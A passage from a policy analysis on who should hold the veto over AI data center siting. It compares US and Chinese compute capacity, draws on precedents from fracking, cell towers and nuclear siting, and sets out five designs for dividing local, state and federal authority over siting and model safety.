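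China's Horinger data center is estimated to have the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed it. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. Even at the top of the interval, Horinger would have about 12% of Colossus 2's capacity. A 500 MW American campus with about 180,000 H100s would have more than twice Horinger's computing power, so a single county board can turn away more AI capacity than one of China's biggest sites has.

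China's main shortage is chips, not land or electricity. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. The tightest constraint is high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But Nvidia should also get more computing out of each unit of memory by then, so the overall gap would close more slowly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Horinger site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, still far below what Colossus 2 has today.

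American export policy could change this faster than any county could. Selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. An H200 has about the same raw speed as an H100, so the sale would equal about 37 Horingers.

A company with fewer chips can narrow the gap in model quality with better algorithms or by training its models on the output of stronger ones. The comparison of sites therefore probably overstates how far ahead American AI is.

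### Does delay hand over the lead, or spend it?

Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, opposed a national moratorium, saying, "I refuse to help hand the lead in AI to China." Two former senators, Saxby Chambliss and Kent Conrad, make the same argument at more length in Roll Call's *Trump-Xi summit underscores risk of outright data center bans* (2026). They count more than 300 communities with bans or moratoria and contrast this with China's plan to double its data center capacity by 2030. West Virginia's legislature also cited competition with China when it overrode its counties.

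Chambliss and Conrad also write that "A ban here does not stop AI from being built", which undercuts their argument. If another American community accepts the campus, China gains nothing. Their argument holds only if the project goes abroad or is never built. President Trump's position has the same problem. In August 2026 he wrote that China "could not be happier" with the movement against data centers, but that month he also called the Texas pause a mistake because other communities wanted the projects. The warning about China is stronger against a national moratorium, or several large states pausing at once, because developers might then have no other American site for a refused project.

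The opposite view is that the United States is far enough ahead to give up some of its lead for caution. The racing model partly supports this, because a leader far enough ahead can be completely safe and still win when every team knows where the others stand. If the United States is in that position, the best time to slow down is the next two years or so, before China's chip supply improves.

This view has two weaknesses. First, the US lead over China belongs to several competing companies, and each may set its safety level by its gap with the next American company rather than with China. Second, slower construction may not make companies more cautious. A company whose campus opens a year late could use the year for more testing, or cut testing to make up the time.

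On the present evidence, scattered county refusals do not threaten the American lead in AI, because most projects that fail were speculative, others can move, and China lacks the chips to take advantage. The effect of a long pause across several large states is much less certain. Researchers could help settle this by following each refused project to the developer's next site, to see whether total capacity falls or only moves. They could also check whether chips are sitting in warehouses for lack of buildings or finished buildings are waiting for chips and power, since siting vetoes limit American AI only if buildings are what is scarce.

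Analysts could judge whether a slowdown in construction matters to the race with China by tracking the lag between the best American and Chinese models, as long as they separate the effect of the slowdown from that of changes in chip exports. The hardest effect to observe would be whether delay makes companies more careful. The best evidence would be the companies' own records of how long they test a model before release, which would show whether that time grows or shrinks when new capacity arrives late. Illinois's outside auditors may be able to ask for these records from 2028.

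## What the cases share and five ways to divide the veto

In each of the disputes over gas wells, cell towers, nuclear plants and data centers, one government refused a project, or wanted the power to, and another could try to override it.

| Case | Who refused, and how | Who could override | Ground for the override | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dryden, New York | Town, with a zoning ban on drilling | State legislature | A clause displacing local "regulation" of the industry | Ban stood because the clause did not mention zoning |
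| Longmont, Colorado | City voters, with a fracking ban | State courts | Conflict with the state's production goals | Ban fell in 2016 |
| Denton, Texas | City voters, with a fracking ban | State legislature | Avoiding a patchwork of local rules | City repealed the ban after seven months |
| Munroe Falls, Ohio | City, by requiring its own permits | State courts | The state's "sole and exclusive authority" | Local rules fell in 2015 |
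| Monterey County, California | County voters, with a ban on new wells | State courts | State control over production methods | Ban fell in 2023, but a 2024 law allows such bans |
| Pennsylvania townships | Townships, through ordinary zoning | State legislature | Speeding up drilling | The override itself fell in 2013 |
| Cell towers | Cities and counties, one tower at a time | Federal courts | Delay, missing reasons, weak evidence or an effective ban on service | Localities still refuse towers, and companies built national networks |
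| California reactors | State, with a halt on new plants | Federal courts | Federal control of nuclear safety | Halt stood because the state's reason was economic |
| Yucca Mountain | Nevada, with a formal objection | Congress | The need for a national waste site | Override passed in 2002, but nobody built the repository |
| PennEast pipeline | New Jersey, by resisting the use of its land | Federal regulator and courts | A federal finding of public need | Company won in 2021, then canceled the pipeline |
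| West Virginia data centers | Counties, through any zoning or noise rules | State legislature | Effects beyond local borders; competition with China | Override in force since 2025 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Township, by refusing to rezone | State courts | Unlawful exclusion of a land use | Township settled and the project went ahead |

### Where refusals held

Outright bans usually lost, and Dryden's was the only fracking ban in the table to survive. Conditions did somewhat better, though not everywhere. Denton's ban led to a Texas law that also removed some of the conditions other cities had set. The law reversed a long history of local regulation in cities such as Fort Worth and Arlington, which had detailed oil and gas ordinances (ASU College of Law, 2015).

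A ban can also bring a second kind of lawsuit, from owners who want payment for what they can no longer use. According to R Street Institute's *Texas cities are losing control of fracking*, a local attorney had already sued Denton for a million dollars on this ground, although voters had adopted the ban without the city government's support.

Overrides did not always last. Colorado's legislature gave localities more power three years after Longmont lost in court, and California's did so one year after Monterey County lost. State overrides of local zoning for housing have had similar trouble. Works in Progress' *The NIMBY problem* reports that the reforms with the widest potential effect face "backlash and retrenchment". A county that loses in court may therefore win in the legislature later, though probably too late to stop a campus already under construction.

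Courts decided the close cases, such as those over Dryden's ban and California's halt on reactors, on the wording of the statutes. Legislators now draft with this in mind. West Virginia's act lists the local powers it removes, and Barrett's bill lists the ones it protects, which are land-use, zoning, siting and permitting authority.

A legal victory did not guarantee construction either, as Yucca Mountain and PennEast show. A refusal can also work without a court ever reviewing it. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) describes a county that dropped an exemption for pending applications from its draft moratorium. A developer that had already applied for permits for a 100 MW facility then gave up on the county.

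### Spence's case for letting the neighbors decide

In *The Political Economy of Local Vetoes* (2014), an article about fracking bans, University of Texas professor David Spence asked which level of government was more likely to weigh fracking's costs and benefits well when most people in a state mildly favor it and the people nearby strongly oppose it. He did not try to settle whether fracking was worthwhile.

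The case for the state starts from economists' matching principle, under which the power to regulate an activity should go to the lowest level of government whose borders contain its costs and benefits. Noise, truck traffic and damaged roads fall mostly on people near a well. Tax revenue, cheaper energy and some costs, such as air pollution, spread much further. Most of these effects fall within a state but only some within a town, so the principle favors the state.

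But the matching principle does not account for how strongly people feel. Spence traced this to the utilitarian goal of "the greatest happiness of the greatest number", which does not specify whether to maximize total happiness or the number of happy people. If strength of feeling counts, a ban that greatly helps a few people can be better than a well that slightly helps many. Spence also thought organized business groups would have less influence over a town than over a state legislature, because voters near the wells watch the issue closely but most of the state's voters do not.

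Spence accepted that residents may exaggerate the danger, especially when campaigners emphasize frightening but unlikely harms such as poisoned drinking water. But he argued that people who live far away are biased too, because they enjoy the benefits and can easily discount risks that fall on others. He also expected fears of a new technology to fade with experience, as they did with electric power lines and cars.

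Spence's *Resolving the State vs. Local Fracking Conflict* (UT Austin News, 2014) summarizes his resolution, which was to uphold local bans but give localities more of the gains. They could tax the minerals, take a share of state revenue or receive payments directly from companies. He cited Robert Cheren's finding that local governments with the power to tax minerals or income from them were much less likely to ban fracking. Fershee, a law professor who published a response, considered Spence's test sound.

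The veto determines who has to make an offer in this bargain. If the town can refuse, the company has to offer something for its consent. If the state has overridden the town, residents would have to pay the company to stay away. They are unlikely to do so, because they feel they already own their peace and quiet.

Suppose a campus is worth $20 a year to each of a state's 5 million people, or $100 million in total, and costs each of the host county's 50,000 residents $1,000 a year, or $50 million. The state would approve it and the county would refuse. If the state passed $60 million a year to the county, both would come out ahead. If the campus instead cost each county resident $3,000 a year, or $150 million in total, no payment the state could afford would win the county's consent, and refusing would be the better choice. A state that decides alone would approve the campus in both cases.

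Spence's argument needs adjusting for AI data centers because no single government's territory contains all of their effects. Noise stays in the county, but a new data center can raise bills for everyone in the utility's service region, as AI Now Institute points out. The benefits and dangers of the AI models reach the whole country and beyond. The Washington Examiner opinion article *States shouldn't reap AI benefits without bearing costs* (2026) makes the national version of the argument for matching authority to effects, accusing states that block data centers of putting their own interests first. Applied consistently, this principle would give control over noise to the county, electricity to the state or regional grid, and model safety to the federal government.

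Spence was also not worried that towns would lower their standards to compete for drilling, because companies extract gas wherever they find it. He contrasted this with a factory, which can go anywhere. A data center is like the factory, so a county that wants one may drop conditions to attract it. This is a reason to set statewide minimum standards even if counties keep the veto.

His expectation that fear would fade looks doubtful for data centers. Virginians have more experience with them than almost anyone. Brookings' *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* reports that the share of Virginia voters comfortable with a new data center in their community fell from 69% in 2023 to 35% in 2026. It also reports that only 15% of Americans who oppose data centers nearby mention energy costs as a reason, so lower bills alone might not win much consent.

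### One campus, five designs

Each of the five designs below would lead to a different decision on a hypothetical 1,000 MW campus that a developer wants to build on farmland to train AI models. By the same rough calculation as for the 500 MW campus, it could perform 10^26 operations in about nine days. The county opposes the campus, the state wants the jobs and tax revenue, and the federal government calls it urgent for national security.

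The last column of the table covers a hypothetical in which the campus is built and, six months after it opens, the company finds in its own tests that a model trained there could help someone make a biological weapon.

| Design | Who decides on the site | Time to a siting decision | When the safety concern appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted local veto | County | A few months | County has no power over the model |
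| State override | State | Weeks | State can act only under a separate AI law |
| Local decision under process limits | County, subject to review in court | Up to a year, plus any lawsuit | The siting rules give nobody power over the model |
| Federal safety, local siting | County | A few months | A federal agency could restrict the model, if Congress had created one |
| Federal license plus local consent | County and a federal agency | A few months to refuse, perhaps years to approve | The agency could suspend the license, if the law allowed it |

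The times exclude air permits and the wait for electricity, which could take longer than any of them.

### An unrestricted local veto

When a county board votes against rezoning, the project stops, and some places limit how soon the developer can reapply. Atlanta will not reconsider a rejected application for 24 months, according to the AI Now Institute. Local officials can also insist on information before they back a project. Commissioners in Mooresville, North Carolina, refused to support a $30 billion project without knowing which company was behind it.

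This design has support on the left and the right. AI Now Institute's *Establish Federal Deference to State and Local Power*, which credits the consumer group Public Citizen for the idea, proposes that Congress declare that a president cannot use emergency powers to displace local zoning for data centers. That would matter for a campus that the federal government calls urgent. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) argues that local pauses let technology firms build in the areas that want them, and that a federal ban would push investment overseas.

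Support for local control often depends on the project. When Texas overrode Denton's fracking ban, NRDC's *Yes, in Your Backyard* accused conservatives of hypocrisy for abandoning local government. In 2026, House Republicans wrote two of the main bills to protect local control.

Neither bill would stop a state from overriding its own counties, so a county's veto is safe only if its state agrees to respect it. Pennsylvania has gone furthest toward doing so. It now requires local government consent before it issues permits for a data center, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). R Street Institute's *Abundance Democrats Have a Data Center Problem* criticizes Governor Josh Shapiro's August 2026 executive order on data centers for giving up growth over inflated concerns. A later governor could withdraw the order.

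If the county changed its mind and approved the campus, it would have little influence when the safety concern appeared. AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk* comes close to giving it some by suggesting that cities reserve the right to curb or shut off a data center's electricity in an emergency such as a heat wave. Cutting the power would stop the chips, but the clause is meant to protect households' supply, and the company could have copied the model to another site by then.

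People living near the site gain most from this design, along with any county that accepts the project instead. The landowner loses the sale, and the state may lose the campus.

### State override

With an override like West Virginia's, the state could certify the campus within 14 days, and the county's opposition would have no legal effect. The *Digital Infrastructure & Ratepayer and Resource Protection Accord*, from ALEC, a conservative group that drafts policies for state legislators, says that policy should let data centers grow by default and rejects outright bans and moratoria. A legislature that agreed would have a reason to override its counties.

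Spence's bargaining argument is the main objection to a state override. An override takes away the county's power to hold out for a better offer, so the legislature decides the county's share of the gains. West Virginia gives the host county 30% of the new regular property tax, which could be fair, but the county had no chance to refuse it.

The state could prepare for the safety concern by attaching reporting conditions to its certification, but a state that overrides its counties to attract a campus has little incentive to do so.

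Developers gain the most, followed by the state treasury. An override could be politically fragile because data centers are so unpopular, but a later repeal would probably not affect a campus already built.

### Local decisions under process limits

de Boer (2026), in *State Intervention in Local Zoning*, proposes "light preemption", in which states discipline local zoning through procedural mandates and objective standards, as some have done for housing. Under a version modeled on the cell tower law, the county would have up to a year to decide on the 1,000 MW campus and could still refuse it with written reasons and evidence. The developer could then sue, which might add another year or more. Washington's view that the campus is urgent would not change the standard.

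How much power the county keeps depends on who writes the standards. Suppose the state sets a noise limit and a minimum distance from homes, and requires counties to approve any campus that meets them. A good developer could meet both, and the county would only check measurements. If the state wants the campus, it has reason to write standards that the campus can pass. Automatic approval after a missed deadline would also shift power to the developer.

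Housing reform gives reason for modest expectations. Works in Progress finds that many dramatic state reforms have yet to show a positive effect on construction, plausibly because legislators had to limit them to specific areas to get them passed.

This is the closest of the five designs to the middle course that several commentators, including Turner Lee and West of Brookings, wanted in 2026. A column in The Hill describes a moratorium, a preemption law and a federal mandate as blunt tools that policymakers use once a backlash has stalled projects. Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* suggests that officials and companies address residents' concerns through transparency and early consultation, before a pause becomes necessary. None of these proposals specifies who should prevail if a county still refuses after hearing everything.

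Process limits help developers with strong applications and counties with enough staff to build a record. Part of the industry already seems to expect to have to persuade local voters. Axios reports that Build American AI, an advocacy group, has $50 million to defend data centers in key states, starting with Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin.

### Safety to Washington, siting to the county

The White House framework of March 2026 comes closest to this design. A bill described by S&P Global would divide authority over electricity in a similar way, giving FERC, the federal energy regulator, clear authority over connecting customers of 100 MW or more to interstate power lines, with a final rule due in 18 months. States and localities would keep their authority over siting, permitting and construction.

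This would give the developer of the 1,000 MW campus a faster route to electricity, but the developer could not use it until the county rezoned the land. The state could still override the county, since the framework leaves decisions about where to build to the states.

Some in the industry doubt that Washington would accept a local refusal indefinitely. Scott Segal of the law firm Bracewell says the country will end up building data centers because "it's too important" (Bracewell, 2026). The firm cites past fights over gas pipelines and long-distance power lines as precedents for a federal override.

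This design handles the safety concern better than the previous three if Congress creates an agency that can stop the company from releasing the model, wherever the company trained it. Without the agency, the design only takes power away from the states. An agency under a president who had called the campus urgent might also be reluctant to interrupt work there.

AI companies would gain a single set of safety rules. California, New York and Illinois would probably lose at least part of their own laws on frontier AI developers.

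### A federal license on top of local consent

The last design adds a federal veto without removing the local one. Nuclear reactors have worked this way for decades, needing both a federal license and any approvals their state requires. No bill would do exactly this for AI safety, but the conditions for ending the Sanders moratorium come close. They include federal review of AI products and a community's right to reject a data center. In November 2026 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, also called for a data center moratorium, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

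The most detailed text is a 2026 discussion draft by Senator Ed Markey. It would require the owner of a planned data center above 50 MW to get a certificate from the FCC, before building, that construction would not harm the public interest. The FCC would consider nine subjects, including air, water, noise, energy costs and jobs, and would have to consult local zoning boards. It would check compliance every two years and invite public comment, and it could fine violators. A savings clause would leave state and local rules on data centers in place.

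The county's refusal would be enough to block the 1,000 MW campus at the first step. The license would matter if the county relented, perhaps in exchange for a share of the revenue. Markey's draft sets no deadline for the FCC's evaluation, and federal officials might be tempted to rush a project they considered urgent. The certificate would also not address the safety concern, because none of the nine subjects is the behavior of AI models.

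Congress could add model safety to the list and assign it to an agency with the right expertise. It would also have to change the timing, because the campus could finish a large training run in days and a check every two years would find a problem long afterward. The operator would need to report dangerous test results immediately, and the agency would need clear authority to suspend operations. Markey's draft includes fines and other remedies but does not expressly include suspension.

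The size threshold would be hard to set. By the same rough calculation, a 50 MW site could perform 10^26 operations in about six months, so even Markey's threshold would miss some large training runs. Raising it to cover only the largest clusters would exempt ordinary cloud data centers but miss more of these runs. The draft counts facilities with the same owner in the same utility area as one data center, which would make it harder to avoid the rule by dividing a campus into small buildings, but a company could still spread its sites across several utilities.

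Under this design, neighbors would keep their veto and safety regulators would gain continuing authority over the sites that matter most. Companies that already own large campuses might also benefit if Congress exempted existing sites, because new competitors would need two approvals that those companies never needed.
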